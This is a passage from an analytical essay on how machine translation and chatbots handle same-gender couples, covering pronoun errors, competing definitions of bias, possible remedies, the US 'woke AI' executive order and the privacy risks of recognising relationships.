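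The arithmetic doesn't determine the value of *k*. The stigma attached to same-gender couples is a reason to set it above 1. However, a straight man might also be very upset if a translation described him as a woman with a wife, and in a country that punishes same-gender relationships the mistake could put him in danger.

How often each person encounters an error may matter more than how bad each error is. Suppose a man and a woman each translate ten sentences a year about their wives. If a system correctly identifies the gender of 99% of nouns and matches the pronoun to it, each of them would see a wrong pronoun about once in ten years. If a system always writes "his", the man would never see a wrong pronoun and the woman would see ten a year. Anyone who thinks repeated misdescription does more harm than an occasional slip has a good reason to prefer the first system, even if both made the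 same total number of errors across all users.

### Stories with no right answer

A love story about a man and a woman is not an error if the prompt asks only for two people who fall in love. Any complaint has to be about the pattern across many stories, such as the 2 queer couples that Gillespie counted in 398. A pattern like this can be biased even when no single story is an error.

The base-rate defence does not apply to these stories. When a system translates the Finnish sentence, there is usually a real or imagined person whose gender it has to guess, and guessing the common case makes it right more often. A new love story has no couple until the system invents one, so writing about a man and a woman every time doesn't make it more accurate.

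One argument for calling the pattern bias relies on the idea that like cases should be treated alike. Johnson discusses the old example of a donkey standing midway between two identical bales of hay. It has to pick one or starve, and neither choice is wrong, but a donkey that always went left would seem biased. If couples of every kind suit the prompt equally well, a system that almost always writes about one kind would seem biased in the same way.

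Shah and colleagues define a more formal version, outcome disparity, as a difference between the distribution of a system's outputs and an "ideal distribution" that the researcher chooses for the task. They also describe overamplification, in which a system exaggerates a pattern in its training data. In one image collection, 58% of the captions about a person in a kitchen mentioned women, but standard systems trained on it described the person as a woman 63% of the time. A language model would also be overamplifying if same-gender couples appeared in 2% of the love stories in its training text but only 0.2% of the love stories it wrote. A critic could show this without deciding what share would be just, but would need access to the training text.

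The main argument against calling the pattern bias is that nobody has established the right distribution. Shah and colleagues suggest measuring the gap with

*D* = 2(log *p* − log *q*),

where *p* is the ideal share and *q* is the system's share. Suppose that 1% of a system's stories are about same-gender couples. Using natural logarithms, *D* is 0 if the ideal share is also 1%, about 2.8 if it is 4%, and about 7.8 if it is 50%. The score depends as much on the chosen ideal as on the system.

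*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* raises a moral objection to imposing egalitarian accounts of bias on others. Calling an algorithm biased often means demanding that its makers correct it, compensate people or restrict its use, and the paper argues that such demands require public justification. A company that wants its stories to reflect what most users expect could reasonably ask why it should accept an egalitarian ideal it does not share.

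Users' preferences may also favour the common case. Suppose that 95% of the people who leave the couple open want a man and a woman, and 5% want a same-gender couple. A system that always writes about a man and a woman would satisfy 95% of them. One that varied its stories in the same proportions, without knowing who wanted what, would satisfy

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%.

However, this calculation assumes that everyone who leaves the couple's genders unspecified has a preference. Many probably don't mind, since those who do can say so in the prompt. If most don't mind, varying the genders disappoints few people.

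Shah and colleagues suggest that researchers who cannot agree on an ideal distribution might still agree on which direction it should move. Someone who thinks 2% of love stories should be about same-gender couples and someone who thinks 10% should be could both object to a system that writes almost none. Someone who wants every story to feature the most common type of couple would disagree with both.

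It is therefore fairly easy to call the pattern bias in the neutral sense, in which a coin can be biased. Calling it bias as a criticism also requires the premise that same-gender couples deserve a place in stories when the couple's genders are left open. Kelly distinguishes between the two senses, but Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against having a separate neutral sense. Stinson (2022), in *Conceptual Issues in Algorithmic Bias*, argues that statistical biases can lead to morally important ones. A skew in stories could do so if it helped to keep same-gender couples out of sight, but showing this would require evidence about readers as well as counts of couples.

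### What researchers mean by bias against gay people

Researchers who claim to have found bias related to sexuality often don't explain what they mean by sexuality. Hobbs judged that only 14 of the 55 papers in his survey defined sexuality to some extent. Another 38 underspecified it, leaving readers to infer a definition from the methods or data, and the other 3 gave no clear basis for inferring one. A claim that a system is biased against gay people is unclear if readers can't tell whom or what the researchers counted as gay.

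Forty of the papers represented sexuality with a list of identity words, such as "homosexual" and "asexual". "La abogada besó a su esposa" contains no such word, so a test that only swaps identity words would miss the mistranslation. Hobbs recorded only one paper, Stewart and Mihalcea's, as using relationships between gendered words instead. Their measure can find couples whom nobody has labelled, but it does not test how a system treats the word "gay".

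Hobbs's table of how papers measure bias has 18 categories, and they don't all measure the same thing. Fourteen papers compared the probabilities that a model assigns to words or sentences. This method might count a model as biased for assigning "his wife" a higher probability than "her wife", though that preference accurately reflects English and harms a translation only when it overrides the source text. Fifteen papers checked whether a tool gave correct results, which is much closer to what users of a translation service care about.

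Some tests are too poorly designed to support any claim about sexuality. CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired sentences for measuring stereotypes, includes a sentence about people who disobeyed God and started kissing. They are described as lesbians in one version and as white in the other. Hobbs objects that "white" is a racial label, not a counterpart to "lesbians". If a model scored one version as more likely, nobody could tell whether race, sexuality or the oddness of the sentence was responsible.

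Weber and colleagues surveyed 86 papers and found that about 30% dealt with pronouns, 14% with slurs and identity terms, and 16% with stereotypes and under-representation. They explain some translation errors as they might any ordinary error, by the rarity of "her wife" in training data, though Stewart and Mihalcea call the same kind of mistake bias. The two descriptions are compatible, because a mistake that probably comes from rare training examples can still follow the one-sided pattern that Stewart and Mihalcea object to.

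The technical meaning of "bias" adds to the confusion. Calado quotes an influential 2017 paper on word associations, which says that in machine learning the term generally means prior information that intelligent action requires, and adds that such information can be problematic if it comes from harmful parts of human culture. Calado objects that this brings a definition of bias from social discrimination into machine learning and so conflates the two senses. Both sides of this dispute can confuse them. A defender may argue that nobody should object to biased translations because all learning needs bias, while a critic may find a statistical preference in a model and conclude, without further evidence, that it harms someone.

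Vague definitions also make claims of bias hard to test or act on. Suppose a company stops its translator from changing "her wife" to "his wife" and announces that it has removed the bias against gay people. A critic replies that the company's chatbot still writes only straight love stories. Both could be right, because they are applying different standards to different products. Weber and colleagues describe a cat-and-mouse game in which researchers keep demonstrating bias in existing models, while developers rarely adopt the methods for reducing it. They blame the difficulty of using these methods at scale, but developers also need to know which measurement is supposed to change.

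Very rigid definitions also have drawbacks. Weber and colleagues warn that fixed categories can oversimplify queer people's experience, and that the connotations of words change. "Transvestite", for example, was once an inoffensive or clinical term but has since gained negative associations. A list of acceptable words can therefore go out of date even if researchers defined it carefully.

A precise claim about a pronoun is less vulnerable to this problem. "The service gets the pronoun wrong more often for same-gender couples than for different-gender couples when the noun determines the correct pronoun" specifies the behaviour, the comparison and the standard. Anyone with access to the service can check whether it is still true.

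## What a fairer default would be

A company that acknowledges its translator gets the pronoun wrong more often for same-gender couples still has to decide what the translator should do instead. The best answer may be different for a chatbot that writes love stories. Two inputs are enough to compare the options: "la abogada besó a su esposa" and Gillespie's request for a story in which two people fall in love.

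### Five policies

| Policy | The Spanish sentence | The love story | Main cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the majority case | "The lawyer kissed his wife" | Always a man and a woman | A woman with a wife gets a false translation, and has to ask for stories about couples like hers |
| Follow the input strictly | "The lawyer kissed her wife" | No guidance, because the prompt leaves the couple open | A typing error in the noun can produce a wrong pronoun |
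| Use neutral wording | "The lawyer kissed their spouse" | Two characters who are both "they" | The translation drops facts that the Spanish gives, and the story is harder to follow |
| Show alternatives or ask | "Her wife" and "his wife" side by side | A question about the characters | Extra reading or typing, and one of the two translations is wrong |
| Vary outputs in set proportions | Sometimes "her wife", sometimes "his wife" | A same-gender couple in, say, one story in twenty | Translations become unreliable, and some readers get a couple they did not expect |

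Following the input is clearly best for the Spanish sentence. It also doesn't require the company to list the relationships it recognises. For example, given "la abogada vive con su esposa y su novio" ("the lawyer lives with her wife and her boyfriend"), a system that chose each pronoun from the word for the partner would write "his wife and her boyfriend". A system that followed the gender of "abogada" would get both pronouns right, even if its developers had never thought about bisexual or polyamorous people.

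A system can't follow the input strictly unless it reads enough of it, because the clue to a person's gender is sometimes in another sentence. A biography might begin "Ana es abogada. Vive con su esposa." The second sentence has no subject, so a system that reads it alone has only the word "esposa" as a clue to Ana's gender. Stella (2021), in *A Dataset for Studying Gender Bias in Translation*, explains that neural systems traditionally translate each sentence separately, and that Google has been researching how to use the surrounding text to get gender right.

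Neutral wording is technically easy. In *They, Them, Theirs*, Sun, Webster and colleagues (2021) trained a model to rewrite English with the singular "they", and it got fewer than 1% of words wrong. Neutral wording suits the Finnish "hän suuteli puolisoaan", which leaves both people's genders open, but it would hide the lawyer's gender, which the Spanish makes clear. In fiction, avoiding gendered pronouns can be clumsy, especially in a love story, where it has to be done for two characters. Bing's creative mode avoided pronouns for the bullied student Riley by repeating the name, and in one passage that Gillespie quotes, four sentences in a row begin with "Riley".

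Gillespie suggests that a chatbot could ask the user to say more about the characters before writing a story. This would remind users that their own assumptions are not the only possibilities. But the chatbot could just as well ask about the characters' country, race, age, health, money and jobs, and Gillespie expects that users would leave for a "less finicky tool". A chatbot could write the story first and then offer to change the couple, which would be less of a burden.

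Varying the output makes sense only for the story. Gillespie mentions two ways to do it: raising the temperature, or adding an instruction to the user's prompt for the model to vary its characters. Rios-Sialer cites research suggesting that a higher temperature increases incoherence more than novelty, so adding instructions seems more promising.

### Gendered translations at Google and Apple

Google Translate used to choose "he" when translating the Turkish for "he/she is a doctor" and "she" for "he/she is a nurse", as Melvin Johnson (2020) recalls in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*. Since December 2018 it has shown both a feminine and a masculine translation for some sentences. At first, Google Research used a trained classifier to detect which Turkish sentences were ambiguous. VentureBeat's *Google debuts AI in Google Translate that addresses gender bias*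 describes a 2020 method that rewrites an initial translation. Google used it to extend the feature to translations from English to Spanish and from Finnish, Hungarian and Persian to English.

That list did not include Spanish to English, and the lawyer's sentence isn't ambiguous, so the feature addresses a different problem. When Stewart and Mihalcea tested Google's service in 2023, five years after the launch, it chose the right pronoun in fewer than 51% of the same-gender sentences.

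The feature could work well for the Finnish "hän suuteli vaimoaan", which can equally mean "he kissed his wife" or "she kissed her wife", but only if the system offers both translations. According to Google's *Get gendered translations*, Google Translate does so for single words in several languages and for short phrases and sentences in fewer, and the feature doesn't yet work everywhere in the product. Fairslator's *Machine translation bias removal tool* says that Google shows both versions only for textbook sentences such as "I am a doctor", not for longer ones. However, the page promotes a rival product and acknowledges the lack of a proper comparison.

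Google labels the two versions "feminine" and "masculine", which is clear enough when a sentence is about one person. But "The lawyer married the teacher" has four Spanish translations, because each noun can be masculine or feminine. Apple's *Improving How Machine Translations Handle Grammatical Gender Ambiguity* criticises earlier systems that made everyone in a sentence the same gender. Such a system would offer a marriage between two men and one between two women, but not one between a man and a woman, which is the most common kind. Apple's Translate app lets users choose from all the combinations when they translate from English into Spanish, French or Portuguese.

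This treats couples better, but the number of versions doubles with each person whose gender is unspecified, so a sentence about a lawyer, a teacher and a doctor has eight. The versions also include only masculine and feminine forms. Google said in 2018 that it was thinking about non-binary gender but had left it out of the launch.

### Balanced training data

Balanced data would address the likely cause of the mistranslation. If "her wife" appeared in the training data as often as "his wife", the word "wife" would no longer be a clue to the pronoun, and the system would have to use the noun the pronoun refers to. Gaut and colleagues balanced their data by discarding sentences, but the imbalance between different-gender and same-gender couples is much larger than the one they corrected. If women were the subject of 100 out of 10,000 sentences about people with wives, discarding sentences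 until the numbers were equal would leave only 200.

Developers could instead add artificial sentences with correct translations to the training data. Templates like Stewart and Mihalcea's can generate thousands with little effort. The system might learn only the templates, so a fair test would need sentences that don't follow them.

Balance reduces accuracy when the source leaves gender open. For "hän suuteli vaimoaan", a system that treats both pronouns as equally likely and shows only one translation is right half the time, while one that always guesses "his wife" would nearly always be right. Balanced data would therefore work best in a product that also shows alternatives.

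### Sampling for unusual stories

Rios-Sialer proposes a family of methods, called "xeno-reproduction", for making a model produce less typical text. One of them changes the probability of each possible story *y* in proportion to how unusual it is:

new *P*(*y*) ∝ *P*(*y*) × e^(*β* × *d*(*y*)).

Here *d*(*y*) measures how far the story is from the model's average story, and *β* sets how strongly the system favours unusual ones. In the nurse experiment, the average scores with no supplied opening were 0.017 for a male nurse, 0.726 for a female nurse, 0.990 for a different-gender couple and 0.000 for a same-gender couple. A story about a female nurse and a man scores 0, 1, 1 and 0, so

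*d* = √((0.017² + 0.274² + 0.010² + 0²) / 4) ≈ 0.14.

The same calculation for other stories shows what the method would favour.

| Story | *d* | Boost compared with the usual story, if *β* is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse with a man | 0.14 | 1 |
| Male nurse with a woman | 0.61 | 11 |
| No clear genders at all | 0.61 | 11 |
| Female nurse with a woman | 0.72 | 18 |
| Male nurse with a man | 0.93 | 53 |

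Male couples would get about three times the boost of female couples, because a female nurse is already typical. A vague story would get the same boost as one about a male nurse and his wife.

A developer using this method still has to choose a proportion. Suppose that one story in 1,000 is about two men and the rest are of the usual kind. Setting *β* to 5 would raise the share to 5%, and setting it to 10 would raise it to 74%. The method also can't help with stories that the model never writes, since multiplying zero by anything gives zero. Same-gender couples averaged 0.000, so a developer might have to generate thousands of stories to find any to favour.

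A second version of the proposal scores the whole range of stories a model produces, partly on how balanced that range is. The balance score is highest when all four averages are equal, which would mean as many same-gender couples as different-gender ones. Developers could add constraints to aim for another ratio. Rios-Sialer has not implemented either version, and the nurse experiment measured only the existing defaults.

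No published study appears to have tested side-by-side translations, balanced data or diversity-seeking sampling on same-gender couples. The remedy with the most evidence is to ask for a same-gender couple, since Gillespie got two men falling in love every time he requested them.

### Why not just ask?

Designers might object, as Gillespie acknowledges, that nothing needs fixing if users can have a queer love story whenever they ask for one. He replies that asking "solves only half the problem", because visibility also matters for people outside the minority, who will never ask for such stories. It publicly acknowledges to them, including those who are indifferent or hostile, that same-gender couples belong in society. He compares the objection to saying that one cable channel with Black characters makes them unnecessary on every other channel.

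He adds that people tend to stick with defaults. Some don't know how to write a more specific prompt, and many won't notice that anything is missing, because a story about a man and a woman is a good answer.

The person who asks has to type a few extra words, which is a small burden, though always having to do it is tiresome. Gillespie's argument about everyone else is stronger in principle but rests on an effect that nobody has measured. The size of that effect would matter less if changing the default inconvenienced users very little.

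A small change in the default would reach many readers. About 0.5% of the couples in Gillespie's stories were queer. At that rate, somebody who requests ten stories has a 5% chance of getting at least one about a same-gender couple. If the share were 5%, the chance would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

Readers might not take such a story as the designers intended. Gillespie imagines a user who welcomes it, one who thinks the chatbot has malfunctioned, and one who sees proof of a "woke agenda". None of them can tell how common such stories are, because each sees only their own.

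Relying on readers to ask works poorly for translation, because a reader who knows no Spanish has no reason to suspect that the lawyer is a woman.

### Who would choose the proportion

Gillespie concedes that no proportion is correct. A designer could try to match the share of LGBTQ people in the population, but would have to choose between the American share and the world's, and some people would object to any choice. He still thinks that companies should make their systems less lopsided. He worries more that a few design teams at a few companies would decide for everybody.

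Leaving the systems alone doesn't avoid this concern, because the same companies' products already show same-gender couples at a rate close to zero. The concern is a better argument for openness. Anyone can count the couples in a season of television, but a chatbot writes each story for one user, so outsiders have to run audits like Gillespie's. Companies could publish such counts for their own models, along with any instructions that affect them, so that critics would at least know what the current defaults are.

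### The US order on "woke AI"

Some people object to any change, arguing that the majority default is accurate or that changing it imposes an ideology. The first argument fails for the Spanish sentence, where the default contradicts the source, and it doesn't apply to a couple the chatbot invents. The second has official support in the United States. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which criticises diversity, equity and inclusion and says it includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs".

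The order's main example is an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images. The translator that turned the lawyer into a man made the same kind of mistake, since both systems changed details that the input had already determined. People who disagree about love stories could therefore agree on a rule against such errors.

The order covers only large language models that federal agencies buy, and it says the government should hesitate to regulate what AI models do in the private market. It requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, and forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. It does not mention sexual orientation, and "sexual representation" may refer only to men and women.

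Nothing in the rule counts against translating "su esposa" correctly. It is less clear whether a chatbot could deliberately vary the genders of the couples it describes. Vendors can comply by disclosing instructions and other documents, so a set proportion of same-gender couples might be acceptable if it were published, even where a secret one was not.

The order was still in force in late 2026. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to write the order's principles into new contracts and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. This guidance expires after two years unless the White House budget office extends it. On 20 October 2026 a Pentagon official reminded the armed forces' buyers that compliance is mandatory, as Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

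Some of the contract language has become milder. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, issued a clause that took effect on 19 October. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause applies when a language model is a material part of the product and handles government data. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency removed the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" and now asks for "reasonable efforts" to make models respond factually. But the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content".

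The Electronic Privacy Information Center and three other groups had objected to an earlier draft. EPIC (2026) warned that nobody had defined "ideological neutrality", so an administration could use the term to push developers towards its own politics. The new phrase is open to a similar complaint. If a prompt says only "two people", a love story about two women is unsolicited, but so is one about a man and a woman. An official who calls only the story about the women ideological is treating the different-gender couple as neutral.

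The order doesn't cover consumer chatbots, but a company that sells one model to both the government and the public might prefer a cautious default for everyone.

### A new norm for couples

Some queer critics would object to the remedy for a different reason. In *The Twilight of Equality?* (2003), Lisa Duggan criticised what she called homonormativity, a gay politics that accepts institutions such as marriage as they are, asks to join them, and settles for a private life of home and shopping.

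Gillespie's stories show how this could happen in a chatbot. By his count, only 7 of the 376 jobs in the love stories were not white-collar. Of the 154 stories about objecting parents that named a holiday, 139 named Thanksgiving. If a developer changed one character's gender in every twentieth story, the new couples would mostly be professionals whose stories lead to marriage. Taylor and colleagues note that queer theorists have criticised the expected life schedule of monogamous marriage and biological children, which weighs on anyone who lives differently, whatever their orientation.

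Counting same-gender couples also leaves people out. A bisexual woman with a husband can't be told apart from a straight wife unless the story mentions her past. Non-binary characters fit neither kind of couple, and some asexual people want no romance. Gillespie's prompt excludes polyamorous relationships by asking for "two people". A developer who sets proportions needs a list of categories, and any group not on it will appear in stories only by accident.

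Duggan's criticism is a good reason not to treat a single percentage as success, but it doesn't justify keeping the present default, since many same-gender couples do want a conventional wedding. It also has little bearing on translation, where the lawyer has already said that she has a wife.

### When recognition exposes people

Systems that recognise same-gender couples can put those couples in danger. Dozens of countries still punish same-gender sex, and police there could run a relationship predictor on messages from a seized phone. Suppose they have the messages of 100,000 pairs of men, of whom 1,000 pairs are couples. A model that recognises 70% of the couples and wrongly flags 5% of the other pairs would flag 700 couples and 4,950 pairs of friends, relatives or colleagues, who would be in danger too. Raising the model's recall to 90% would make it fairer by the usual measure, but would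 expose another 200 couples.

Sancheti and colleagues want anyone who uses such a system to protect confidentiality and to tell the people it may affect. A responsible company could do both, but the police would not, and anyone can download the open models that Sancheti and colleagues tested.

An accurate translation is less risky, because it reveals only what the writer put in the text. A woman whose letter falls into the wrong hands can't count on a mistranslation to protect her, since even the best service in Stewart and Mihalcea's test preserved the right pronoun about half the time. She would be safer with a translator that let her choose neutral wording.

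Asking users about their relationships creates another record. Rios-Sialer notes that minorities sometimes prefer not to be visible and calls for consent-based approaches. If a user writes "my partner", a chatbot can write "your partner" without needing to find out more.

Fictional couples don't expose anyone by themselves, but a saved request for a gay love story might. If a system sometimes included same-gender couples by default, readers in countries hostile to gay people could come across such a story without asking for it. The same default would also put these stories on the phones of people who never wanted to take that risk.
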